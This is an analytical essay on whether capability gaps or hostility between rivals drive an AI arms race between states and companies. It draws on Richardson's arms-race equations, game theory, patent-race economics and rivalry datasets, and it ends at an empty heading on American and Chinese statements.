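# Capability Gaps and Hostility as Causes of an AI Arms Race

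## What counts as racing, and why its causes are hard to separate

An arms race is a competition in which states build up military power in response to one another. People have used the term since the nineteenth century, first for warships and armies and later for nuclear missiles. Governments and companies now also use it for artificial intelligence (AI), especially when discussing the United States and China. The comparison is loose because frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has military uses but is built by companies, mostly to sell. People usually worry that arms races waste money and may end in war. With AI, they also worry that competitors in a hurry will release systems they do not understand or cannot control.

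Some rivalries turn into intense races while others stay mild. One explanation is capability, including how far the leader is ahead of the next competitor. Another is how hostile the rivals are to each other. The two explanations suggest different remedies, but they are hard to test against each other, partly because the terms are unclear.

The economist Ron Smith's *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020) offers a working definition of arms races as enduring rivalries "between pairs of hostile powers" that lead both to acquire military capability competitively. This works for most purposes, but it is awkward for studying causes because it makes hostility part of every arms race by definition. A more neutral definition of racing is speeding up the development or deployment of a capability because of what a rival has or may soon have, including by accepting more risk. Under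 this definition, the reason for speeding up matters. A company that doubles its computing budget to serve waiting customers is not racing, even if its spending grows at the same rate as that of a company that is.

The sporting metaphor can also mislead. Smith, following the historian Joseph Maiolo, notes that arms races have no finish line. Some people think AI is an exception because the first to build a sufficiently powerful system might gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate rivals and they could not recover. Competitors' belief in such a finish line matters more to racing than whether it exists.

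### Investing, deploying and cutting safety

Racing in AI can mean three kinds of behaviour. A competitor can invest faster, buying more chips and hiring more researchers than it otherwise would. It can deploy models sooner, in products or military service. Or it can cut back on safety by testing less or releasing a model despite known faults.

Higher spending and reduced safety often go together, but not always. A laboratory with a growing budget may spend part of it on longer testing. A defence ministry may rush an existing model into service without paying for any new research. A competitor that is behind and cannot buy enough chips may be unable to invest faster, so it may try to catch up by releasing early or testing less. Evidence that rivalry has raised spending is therefore weak evidence that it has lowered safety.

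The three also differ in how easily outsiders can see them. Large investments show up in company accounts and on building sites. Product launches have public dates, though internal and military uses may not. A skipped safety test leaves hardly any trace, yet people who fear an AI race tend to worry most about developers cutting safety.

### Measuring the gap and the hostility

The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead of the next competitor. It can be measured in test scores, in resources (chips, electricity, money or skilled people), or in months. The gap in months is how long ago the leader's models could first do what the competitor's best model can do now.

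Different measures of the gap can disagree. A competitor with a tenth of the leader's chips may still build models that score nearly as well, and whether it is far behind then depends on whether the next advance requires better ideas or more hardware. If progress speeds up, a constant six-month gap means a growing difference in capability. Smith points out a version of this problem in military data, where spending is an input and countries differ in how much capability they get for it. Governments act on the gap they believe exists, so *A mathematical model of arm races* (2025) tracks both the true and the estimated strength of each competitor.

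Hostility is how much two states expect harm from each other and oppose each other's success. Researchers can look for it in opinion surveys, leaders' speeches, news reports coded as friendly or unfriendly acts, or sanctions and military incidents. These sources capture slightly different things. For example, a public may dislike a country that its own generals do not fear. Sanctions can also overlap with racing. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival is both an unfriendly act and a form of lead maintenance, the leader's effort to keep its advantage by moving faster or by slowing the laggard. An analyst who counts the ban as both hostility and racing will find a correlation that the double counting created.

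Modellers measure hostility with a number called enmity, which represents how bad a rival's victory is compared with a shared disaster. Older models place relations between states on a scale from friendship to hostility and use a state's position on it to measure intent. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent" on the stability* of an international system treats intent and military capability as separate, which is easier to do in a model than in practice.

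Even with an agreed measure, the claim that the gap drives racing leaves open whether a wider gap would make things better or worse. A narrow gap may spur both sides, since either could plausibly finish ahead. A wide gap may alarm the laggard and make it hurry (catch-up pressure), or persuade it that the contest is lost, so that it reduces its effort (the discouragement effect).

The two sides may also react differently. *Arms Races* compared two models on data from seven historical races and found more support for the one in which the leader and the follower respond by different rules. In that model, each fixed addition to the leader's arms multiplies the follower's by a constant factor, while the leader responds to a given percentage rise in the follower's arms with a fixed percentage rise of its own. A single estimate of the gap's effect would therefore average two different reactions.

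### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing down the causes of war as equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race is still the usual starting point. Let x be one country's level of arms and y its rival's. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one country's arms are growing. In the first equation, k is how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, a is the burden of cost, which slows the country's arming more the more arms it has, and g is a standing grievance, which would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. In the second, l, b and h are the corresponding quantities for the other country.

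If the two countries are identical, each stops building when kx − ax + g = 0, that is, when x = g/(a − k). With k = 0.5, a = 1 and g = 1, both settle at 2. Doubling the grievance g to 2 makes both settle at 4, and so does raising the reaction k to 0.75 while keeping g at 1. Someone who saw only that both countries had doubled their arms could not tell whether grievance or reaction had changed.

At k = 1, the reaction cancels the restraint from cost, and the grievance pushes arms up without limit. Above 1, arms grow exponentially, and the formula gives a negative number, which cannot be a resting point. If the countries are not identical, the race settles only if ab is greater than kl. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret this condition as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear.

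Grievance and reaction are different kinds of cause, even when they lead to the same level of arms. More grievance raises the level at which the two sides settle, but no amount of it stops them from settling, whereas a stronger reaction can. Faria and Martynyuk show another difference by adding a delay for intelligence gathering, parliamentary debate and factory building. For two identical countries, their condition for stability reduces to a delay shorter than π/(2(a + k)). With a = 1, that is about 1.05 units of time when k is 0.5 and about 0.90 when k is 0.75. Grievance does not affect this limit. Past it, any small lead passes back and forth between the two countries and grows each time.

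Hostility as defined above belongs partly in g and partly in k, because it includes the expectation of harm, and a state that expects harm will surely react more strongly to its rival's weapons. Richardson himself suspected that much of what people blame as aggressive intention is really defensiveness, which belongs in k. His equations even allow a race between two contented countries. With k = 1.5, a = 1 and g = −1, each side would rather disarm, and both do if they start below 2. If both start above 2, they race without limit. This is close to what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which one state's steps for its own safety make another less safe.

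The capability gap is harder to find in the equations, because k multiplies the rival's level of arms regardless of how far ahead or behind the rival is. For two countries with the same k and a, adding the equations shows that their combined arms grow at a rate of (k − a)(x + y) + g + h. A total of 10 therefore grows at the same rate whether it is split equally or nine to one. In this model the gap is a result rather than a cause. It moves towards (g − h)/(a + k), so the side with the larger grievance ends up with a lasting lead.

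Richardson did try a version driven by the gap. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give it as

dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g

with a matching equation for the rival. This version always settles, however large K is. In the worked example both sides stop at 1, because at rest they are level and the reaction to the gap vanishes. Richardson judged the version inadequate on the simple ground that arms races do occur, though he had no doubt that rivalry of this kind had some effect. His result is less damaging to the gap explanation than it looks. It depends on the leader slowing down in proportion to its lead, and a leader intent on lead maintenance would do no such thing.

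The discouragement effect came in through a different change. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) argued that governments hold arms in peacetime partly to overawe possible enemies, so a model should allow for the enemy being overawed. He added a measure of "submissiveness", σ for one side and ρ for the other. The usual form of the first equation is

dx/dt = ky[1 − σ(y − x)] − ax + g

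When the two sides are level, the bracket equals 1 and the reaction is unchanged. When the rival is ahead, the bracket shrinks. With k = 0.5, σ = ρ = 0.1, the leader at 8 and the laggard at 2, the laggard's reaction drops from 4 to 1.6. The leader's rises from 1 to 1.6, because the term that reduces the laggard's reaction increases the leader's. At a gap of 10 the laggard stops reacting, and at larger gaps it disarms in response to its rival's arms.

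In this version the gap does affect the race, but in an odd way. If two countries have identical coefficients, a small lead shrinks while their combined arms are below (a + k)/kσ and widens once they exceed it. With k = 1.5, a = 1 and σ = 0.1, that threshold is about 17. Two nearly equal rivals can therefore race upward side by side for some time before a slight difference starts to grow and one falls away. Richardson called this kind of treatment a caricature, and the figure of 17 doesn't correspond to any real-world quantity. But the model does show how a narrow gap and a wide one can have opposite effects within a single process.

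### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Richardson said his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Game theory studies players who think about their choices and know that their rivals do too. Its central idea is equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Racing is better for each state whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives a real case of this reasoning, a British memorandum on rival railways which acknowledged that if both sides built, both would have spent money and neither would have gained.

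In a stag hunt, each side likes mutual restraint best but, as Jervis stresses, will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can desert to catch a hare. There are two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race. Mutual doubt is enough to cause a race, even if neither side wants an advantage.

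Hostility can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each state might get 4 points for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 if both race and 1 for holding back alone. Suppose each state resents the other's success and subtracts half of its rival's points from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 2, and racing against a restrained rival is worth 2.5. If the rival races, racing too is worth 1 and holding back is worth −0.5. Racing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If each state subtracts more than its rival's full score, both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which is called deadlock.

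A narrow capability gap can also create a prisoner's dilemma, even without resentment. This would happen if, with the competitors close together, racing alone brought a decisive advantage worth 5 points instead of 3. *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?* uses the preferences behind Richardson-type models to work out which game a rivalry is. The possibilities include deadlock and chicken, in which both sides racing is the worst outcome for each. An outsider who sees two states racing cannot tell from that alone which game they are in, let alone what put them in it.

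### Which way the causes run

If racing between two countries rose as the capability gap closed and relations soured, it would be hard to tell how much of the racing was due to each, even with good measures of all three, because the gap and hostility may have caused each other. A leader that felt safe while far ahead may start to see a laggard as a threat once the laggard draws near, so a closing gap can create hostility. Hostility can also change the gap, since a government that distrusts its rival may restrict exports of advanced chips. That may slow the rival down, or it may lead the rival to build its own chip industry and eventually bring it closer. Racing also affects both the gap and hostility, because a laggard that hurries may catch up and will probably frighten the leader in doing so.

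Richardson treats grievance as a constant, so it is not part of this circle. Faria and Martynyuk instead let hostility vary with the arms levels of both countries, up to a ceiling. Their model is more believable, but it makes the researcher's question harder to answer. If weapons and hostility increase each other, there may be no fixed share of the race that can be attributed to either.

Historical data do not easily separate the causes of an arms race. Richardson tested his model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the total, and the four points lay close to a straight line. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* puts the slope at about 0.73 a year, which is an estimate of k − a, the difference between reaction and burden. The fit does not give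 either value separately. And because Richardson added the two alliances' budgets together, the test could not measure the effect of the gap between them.

Smith observes that exponential growth in spending may also come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, with no reaction to the rival, or from two countries both responding to a third. Some scholars think such internal pressures are the main cause. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith cites, called the action-reaction account of weapons programmes highly dubious at best. In AI the obvious internal pressure is commercial demand, which could make American and Chinese companies expand at the same time even if neither country cared what the other did.

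More elaborate statistics help only where there are enough data. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, showed that with six observations and four explanatory variables, a model must account for more than 99 per cent of the variation before its fit counts as statistically significant. Arms races are often short, and frontier AI has a short history too, so a researcher who wants to include the gap, hostility, commercial demand and domestic politics will have too few years of data. The way rivals react to each other may also change. Smith reports that military spending by India and Pakistan fitted a Richardson-type pattern fairly well from 1962 to 1997, and that the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

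One way to separate the causes is to compare how a state responds to different countries. If it races against a hostile competitor but not against an equally capable friend, hostility must be part of the reason. But friends usually differ from enemies in other ways, such as how much they trade and whether they share military secrets. Another way is to look at the order of events, since a cause should come before its effect. But a government that expects to lose its lead in three years may start to race, and to talk of its rival as an enemy, while it is still ahead on every published measure.

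## The case that the capability gap drives racing

The best support for the view that capability gaps drive racing between states comes from economists' models of patent races. Companies competing for a patent are rarely hostile to each other and don't risk invasion if they lose, yet some patent races are intense and others end almost as soon as they start. Economists have explained much of this difference by how far apart the firms are. Political scientists add motives that companies mostly lack. A state that is behind may fear domination, and a leading state that expects to lose its position may try to hold its rival back, in the extreme case by war.

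### Why a small lead can end a race

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) introduces the discouragement effect with a running race in which running hurts more the faster one goes. A runner who starts well behind may decide that chasing is pointless, and the leader can then jog to the finish. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that under some conditions any lead, however small, is enough to make the follower give up.

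In the simplest model, two firms work on the same invention. Research costs each firm a fixed amount per month, and a firm's chance of making the discovery in any month rises with its experience. The prize would cover one firm's research costs but not both firms', so both would expect to lose money if neither dropped out. One firm starts slightly earlier, and each knows exactly how much experience the other has.

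Research loses money at first and becomes profitable later, because the chance of a discovery keeps growing. If both firms persist, the leader will eventually have enough experience to expect a profit from continuing, even if its rival never quits. When that day comes, the follower has slightly less experience and still expects a loss from continuing, so it quits. Both firms can predict this. The day before, the leader therefore stays in because it has to hold on for only one more day, and the follower has no reason to pay for research it would abandon the next day. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the follower never starts.

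Because discovery is partly luck, a follower only a week behind might win almost as often as the leader if it competed. It stays out because it can never become the favourite, since the leader will have more experience as long as it keeps working.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found something similar in a race without luck, where the firms take turns. The winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Whether a firm is far enough ahead depends on distance, but also on how much each firm wants the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. A firm that is behind can scare off the leader if it wants the prize much more.

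### Why uncertainty keeps the laggard in

The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake and on the leader seeing everything the follower does. Fudenberg's group relaxed each condition in turn. In one version, the invention needs a preliminary breakthrough, which either firm may make first by luck. A follower that makes it first becomes the favourite, so a follower can benefit from staying in the race for a while, provided the leader is not too far ahead.

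In another version, progress doesn't depend on luck, but each firm learns of its rival's latest move only after a delay. In each period a firm can stand still, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than double the cost of one. A firm two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader continues one step at a time. When the firms are level, both advance two steps per period, at least when the finish is near enough for the prize to cover the cost.

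When the gap is one step, both firms choose their moves at random. Suppose the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1, and a sprint of two steps costs 3. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two, and a tie splits the prize. If the leader always took a single step, the follower would sprint and share the prize. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would give up, and the leader could have won with a single step for less money. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 70 per cent of the time and the follower 20 per cent.

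In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, halving the delay halves the largest gap at which the follower still competes. A bigger prize makes level rivals start sprinting further from the finish, but has no effect once the gap is two steps or more. If this carries over to AI, talk of enormous stakes should intensify a close race but not a lopsided one. Secrecy should let a laggard compete from further behind, because AI companies can test each other's released models but usually not the ones still inside the laboratory. A laggard can therefore hope to draw level before anyone notices.

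When progress is uncertain, a growing gap discourages effort gradually. Vickers illustrates this with a tug-of-war, in which the prize goes to the first player to get a set number of stages ahead. If each player's effort is 1 when they are level, then at a gap of one stage the leader still works at 1 but the follower drops to a half. At two stages the leader works at a half and the follower at an eighth, and at three stages they work at an eighth and a sixty-fourth. Their combined effort falls from 2 when they are level to about 0.14 at a gap of three.

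Most research races have a finish line, so Vickers also computed a race of three stages. Two rivals with one stage left each work more than twice as hard as two rivals with three stages left. But being close to the rival can raise effort more than being close to the finish. Against a follower with three stages left, a leader with two left works at 0.308 times the value of the prize, while a leader with one left works at only 0.170 times. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, reached the same general conclusions that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows.

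People in laboratory experiments behave roughly like this, though not reliably. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that players invested most when tied and least when behind. It also describes an earlier experiment (Zizzo, 2002) in which leaders did not invest more than followers.

### Competition and the inverted U

Data from companies give the closeness argument some support. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation followed an inverted U, rising with competition up to a point and then falling.

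Their explanation depends on the gap between firms. When two firms are level, fierce competition reduces both firms' profits, so each has a strong reason to innovate and escape it. A laggard already earns little, so fierce competition mainly reduces what it would earn after catching up, and it tries less hard. As competition increases, level firms innovate faster and pull apart, while laggards take longer to catch up. More industries then have a clear leader and a discouraged follower, and innovation falls overall.

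The curve plots innovation against competition, so it is not direct evidence that innovation peaks at a particular gap. But Aghion and colleagues also found that industries whose firms were technologically close had more patents at any given level of competition, and that more competitive industries had wider gaps. If the same is true of AI, a close race may not stay close for long, because the effort that closeness produces tends to separate the rivals. The study is about investment, and its patent counts don't measure whether firms also took more risks.

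### The laggard that fears domination

A firm that leaves a patent race gives up only its chance of the prize, but a state may have much more to lose. Suppose a laggard has a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10 and must spend 3 to compete. Competing brings in 1 on average, which is less than 3, so the laggard should quit. Now suppose that the winner will also dominate the laggard, a loss of 40, whether the laggard quits or competes and loses. Competing then gives it a 10 per cent chance of gaining 10 instead of losing 40. That chance is worth 5, which is more than 3, so the laggard should compete. This is the simplest form of the catch-up pressure argument, which holds that the discouragement effect depends on defeat being tolerable.

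Pressure to catch up may also change how the laggard competes. If careful work will almost certainly leave it in second place, a gamble with a small chance of success can look attractive, even if it will usually make things worse. A laggard that cuts its research spending may therefore still be racing if it also tests less.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competition between two AI companies. (Drew Fudenberg also worked on the 1983 paper.) Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and if the most capable AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Even in the model's more cautious equilibrium, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed until it draws level. This is partly because speed has no direct cost in the model. The danger also depends on the leader's position, so the laggard adds no risk by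 catching up. That simplification is reasonable if the main danger is a new and poorly understood capability, but less so if careless deployment of familiar ones can also do great harm.

The catch-up argument has a weak point as a case for the gap: the 40, its figure for how much a government fears domination. That fear depends partly on what the government thinks the winner would do, which it can't learn from the size of the gap.

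### The leader that expects to lose its lead

Lead maintenance is easiest to see in a market with an established monopolist. The monopolist may have no use for a new patent but still want to keep it from a newcomer. Vickers calls this an asymmetrical race because the newcomer wants the patent, while the monopolist only wants to stop the newcomer from getting it. The monopolist has an advantage, sometimes large enough to deter a newcomer that is more efficient and keener to win.

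A leader may also speed up because slowing down would waste its advantage. In one numerical example, Fudenberg and Koh start with a leader exactly at the limit of what is safe and a rival slightly behind. If the rival will race for ever, the leader can slow to the pace of safety work until the rival catches up and then resume racing. This earns it 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, against 0.3448 for racing from the start, a difference of only about 1.5 per cent but enough to rule out the pause. With the same numbers, the leader does better to slow down if it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level, so the size of the lead alone does not determine whether it races.

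*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an idea of how strong these incentives might have to be by modelling three AI laboratories that want to be first to build systems better than human scientists. They take 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. In the main scenario, removing the contest for first place closes over 90 per cent of the resulting difference in the probability of catastrophe. However, Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research and set the strength of the contest to produce that share, so the result is not independent evidence that the contest matters so much.

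In the model, if every laboratory published its findings at once, they would all be exactly level and would slow to the pace of the common rule, partly because none of them could get ahead. This suggests that level rivals race when each of them could pull ahead, and that a gap of zero is not enough by itself to cause racing.

### The preventive motive

Power-transition theory applies a similar idea to war. A.F.K. Organski proposed it in 1958, against the common belief that an even balance of power keeps the peace, and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They argued that a dominant state arranges international rules to suit itself, and that a rising state that dislikes those rules can challenge them only as it nears parity. In their account, the danger of war is greatest around the time the rising state overtakes the dominant one. Organski foresaw China's rise, though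 Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, point out that he was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States.

In this theory, either side could start the war. The leading state has a preventive motive, because it would rather fight now than later from a weaker position. Levy argues in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that the strength of this motive depends on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how inferior it will end up, how likely a later war is, and whether they could win now at an acceptable cost. In 1912 the German chief of staff Moltke treated a later war as certain, calling it unavoidable and adding "the sooner the better".

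A state can feel this pressure while its own power is growing if its rival's power is growing faster. Levy expects the pressure to be weak if the state is overwhelmingly stronger, since it faces no immediate threat. Two states can feel the pressure at the same time if they measure power differently. Levy suggests that before Pearl Harbor, Japan may have feared losing its regional superiority while the United States feared losing its global position. In AI, one government might worry about a shrinking lead in models while the other worries about falling behind in chips.

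The preventive motive does not have to end in war. Levy mentions alliances and industrial revival as alternatives, and either could involve a large AI programme. *Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition?* argues that nuclear weapons now confine such confrontations to diplomacy, and that the United States has started a preventive competition to halt and reverse China's rise. Chip export restrictions would fit that description as well as they fit lead maintenance. The two motives differ in how far the leader will go, since the preventive motive can extend to attacking the laggard's data centres.

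### Gaps of three months, one year and five years

The capability gap matters in all these arguments, but which gap is dangerous depends on the argument. Economists and political scientists mostly developed these arguments for other contests, so the predictions for frontier AI below are inferences.

| Mechanism | Three months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Both sides race hardest | The laggard eases off, and the leader does too, but less | The laggard gives up and the leader chooses its own pace |
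| Catch-up pressure | Strong, though ordinary effort may be enough | Strongest, with shortcuts most tempting | Weak if defeat is tolerable; otherwise the laggard may try theft, sabotage or a long national programme |
| Lead maintenance | Strong, mainly by speeding up | Strong if the gap is shrinking, with time for obstruction to work | Weak |
| Preventive motive | At its peak if parity is what matters, but late for a leader that wants an easy win | Strong if the lead is disappearing quickly | Weak, unless the laggard is near some decisive capability |

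Patent-race theory and the catch-up pressure argument disagree most about very large gaps. Patent-race theory predicts calm when the gap is five years. The catch-up argument predicts that a laggard that expects to be dominated will be closer to desperate. The laggard might be unable to compete in models, but it would still have reasons to steal them or interfere with the leader's work. So even if a large lead gives the leader time to work on safety, as some people argue, that time might not be peaceful.

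When the leader is one year ahead, whether the gap is shrinking may matter more than its size. A leader whose advantage has fallen from two years to one in the past six months has a stronger preventive motive than one that has been a year ahead for a decade. Patent-race models would treat both leads alike if the rivals' positions and abilities were otherwise the same.

In Gan's racing scenario, the danger of a constant gap in months would change over time. Capability rises slowly at first and then very fast, with the second half of the scale taking only about three months. By the model's equations, a rival following the same path three months behind trails by about 4 per cent of the scale at month three, but is only halfway up the scale when the leader finishes. A three-month lead could therefore begin as a close race in which both sides sprint and end as a near-decisive advantage. A laggard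 that foresees this has most reason to hurry before the gap visibly widens.

Knowing which side sped up first would help show how the capability gap drives racing. If the cause is a narrow gap, both sides should speed up at about the same time. The laggard should speed up first if the cause is pressure to catch up, and the leader should if the cause is a desire to maintain its lead or a preventive motive.

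### Why friendly states do not race

The main objection is that capability gaps between friendly states do not cause races. The United States is far ahead of Canada in frontier AI, but Canada's government does not treat this as a threat to its survival. This case alone is weak evidence, because discouragement at being so far behind would also explain why Canada does not compete. Britain and France are stronger evidence, because their nuclear arsenals have been broadly similar in size for decades, which should produce a close race if the gap drives racing, and they have not raced each other.

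Defenders of the gap explanation reply that such states have already settled their conflicts, either because one is clearly stronger or because they are allied. Canada cannot hope to contest American power, so it has adapted to it. Britain and France are allies, and each gains some safety from the other's weapons. On this view, friendship is partly a product of capability, because states learn to get along when they cannot win a contest or when they need each other against someone stronger.

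The first half of the reply can be tested, because it implies that a friend's growing strength should cause alarm once the friend is close to overtaking. The United States overtook Britain around the start of the twentieth century without a war between them. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) treats this sort of outcome as part of a pattern. It argues that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war, that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, and that a declining democracy's response depends on what kind of regime is rising. If that is right, leaders facing similar shifts in power respond differently depending on who the challenger is. This pattern is weaker evidence about racing, which costs far less than war and which democracies have often been willing to do.

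Appealing to alliances means conceding more about the role of intentions. Levy notes that great powers hesitate to rely on allies for long-term security, because alliances tend not to last and domestic politics can upset them. A government that considered only capability would therefore worry about a strong ally. If it doesn't worry, it must be judging what the ally is likely to do with its strength.

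Patent races show that racing does not require hostility. Firms with no ill will towards each other race hard when they are closely matched and only one can win the patent. Britain and France have no comparable prize to compete for, since a new French submarine takes nothing away from Britain. Two states developing AI may or may not be in the firms' position. Both could have many of the benefits of AI, such as new medicines. Only one could have a decisive advantage over the other, but a state has much less reason to fear a friendly state gaining one.

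## The case that hostility drives racing

The example of Britain and France suggests that a capability makes other states race only if they fear its owner. Political scientists have developed this idea mainly in studies of alliances and long-running rivalries. A serious objection is that no government can know what another intends, so prudent governments have to respond to capabilities regardless of who holds them.

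### Threat and power

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will ally against the strongest state. In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), Stephen Walt argues that they ally against the most threatening one, a view he calls balance-of-threat theory. How threatening a state is depends on its overall power, its nearness, its capacity to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. If two states are equally powerful but one seems more aggressive, the theory predicts that others will align against that one.

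Some of Walt's evidence comes from coalitions that were stronger than the states they opposed. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 per cent of the world's industrial production, while Germany and Austria had 19.2 per cent. In 1946, Soviet troops stayed in Iran after British and American troops had left, and Iran's leaders repeatedly asked the United States for help. The United States was much stronger than the Soviet Union, with about 40 per cent of world output in 1950 compared with 13.5 per cent.

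These cases show that power alone does not determine whom states fear. They are weaker evidence that hostility does, because the Soviet Union also bordered Iran. Three of Walt's four components of threat, including proximity, do not concern intentions. The theory is also about alliances, and a state that finds a strong ally may need to arm less.

Alexander Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, gives intentions a much larger role. He observes that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not. As a constructivist, he thinks relations between states depend on what they have come to believe about each other through past dealings. In his view, "material capabilities as such explain nothing", and even the security dilemma arises only among states that distrust each other enough to assume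 the worst.

The comparison is convincing, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because five hundred North Korean weapons would surely alarm Americans more than five. *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival* (Echevarria, 2026) gives the traditional American formula for a threat as capability plus intention. Adding the two literally would make the British arsenal the greater danger. Multiplying them fits Wendt's example better, since a larger arsenal then poses a larger threat only if there is some hostility, and no threat at all if there is none.

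### How researchers identify rivals

Testing the hostility explanation requires a measure of hostility that excludes arming. One method is to count militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identified 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classed 63 as enduring, which usually means at least six disputes over twenty years. Klein, Goertz and Diehl (2006), in *The New Rivalry Dataset*, later paid more attention to whether the disputes were linked, since two states can clash several times over unrelated matters.

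Thompson (1995) argued for identifying rivals by how decision-makers see each other. *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, by Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, defines strategic rivals as states whose leaders have singled each other out as competitors and as enemies who pose at least a potential military threat. France and Germany have not qualified since 1955, because they compete for leadership in Europe without fearing each other. Israel and Lebanon do not qualify either, because Israeli leaders, though worried about attacks from Lebanese territory, do not see the Lebanese army as much of a competitor.

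The two methods produce different lists. The *CBM Dataset Manual*, a guide to data on confidence-building measures, compares 173 strategic rivalries with 290 pairs of states identified by dispute counts. It points out that counting disputes excludes pairs that expect to fight but have avoided it. According to figures in Dreyer's *Perceptions of Rivalry*, 14.5 per cent of the strategic rivalries, or about 25, never had a militarised dispute.

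Relying on perceptions has a different weakness, because a researcher who knows that leaders armed against a neighbour may be more likely to conclude that they saw it as an enemy. This is double counting again. Still, the relationships classified as strategic rivalries are dangerous. *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics*, a chapter of the book by Colaresi and colleagues, reports that strategic rivals opposed each other in 58 of 75 wars.

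People who call a country a rival do not necessarily dislike it strongly. Dreyer reports a 2012 survey of 261 students at an American university, more than half of whom named China as their country's main rival. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant warmer feelings, the students rated the country they had named 44.6 on average and the main rival of their favourite sports team 33.9.

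A graded scale is more useful for studying how hostility affects racing. *Thinking about Peace* (Diehl 2016) describes five levels: severe rivalry, lesser rivalry, negative peace (neither close friends nor bitter enemies), warm peace, and security community, in which war is unthinkable. Diehl places the United States and Britain at warm peace. Greece and Turkey count as rivals even though both belong to NATO, the Western military alliance. Their rivalry weakens the argument that friendly states avoid racing because they are allies, since it shows that allies are not always friends.

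### How hostility leads to racing

Hostility makes losing worse. The laggard in the earlier example has a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10, and must spend 3 to compete. Competing is worthwhile only if it expects to lose more than 20 from a rival's victory. If it would lose 40 by being dominated, but isn't sure a victorious rival would dominate it, it should compete only if it thinks domination more likely than not. Two laggards in the same position could therefore make opposite choices if only one of them trusts the leader.

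Hostility also affects how governments interpret ambiguous acts. Suppose a country buys a large number of AI chips, and a country planning an attack is three times as likely to do this as one that only wants to serve customers. A government that had thought an attack plan 10 per cent likely should now think it 25 per cent likely. One that started at 60 per cent should now be at 82 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, but the second has much more reason to start racing.

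A long rivalry can also lead governments to misjudge each other. Colaresi and colleagues argue that past conflict changes how leaders see new events, so that even harmless ones can lead to escalation. Turks and Greeks drew opposite lessons from the 1974 Cyprus crisis, when Turkey occupied the north of the island in response to a plot to link it to Greece. Turks saw the plot as an attempt at Greek expansion, while Greeks saw the occupation as new evidence of Turkish aggression.

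Enemies find it harder to believe each other's promises. If two governments agreed to slow AI development, each would have to trust the other not to cheat in secret. A hostile government would think cheating more likely and more dangerous. Walt notes that the improvement in American–Soviet relations in the early 1970s broke down as each side accused the other of exploiting it. But reassurance sometimes works. Wendt credits the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev with seeing that Soviet conduct was helping to sustain the Cold War, and with changing that conduct.

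In each country, people who want money for weapons or research benefit from having an enemy. But they may also have reason to exaggerate the danger, in which case the desire for money is causing the hostility. Walt quotes a French official at the World Bank early in the Cold War who wanted to "keep up this indispensable Communist scare" because it brought American aid. Colaresi and colleagues cite Turkish scholars who say most Greek parties habitually quarrel with Turkey. Greek scholars mostly blame resistance in Ankara for the failure to settle the two countries' disputes.

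### American and Chinese statements about AI

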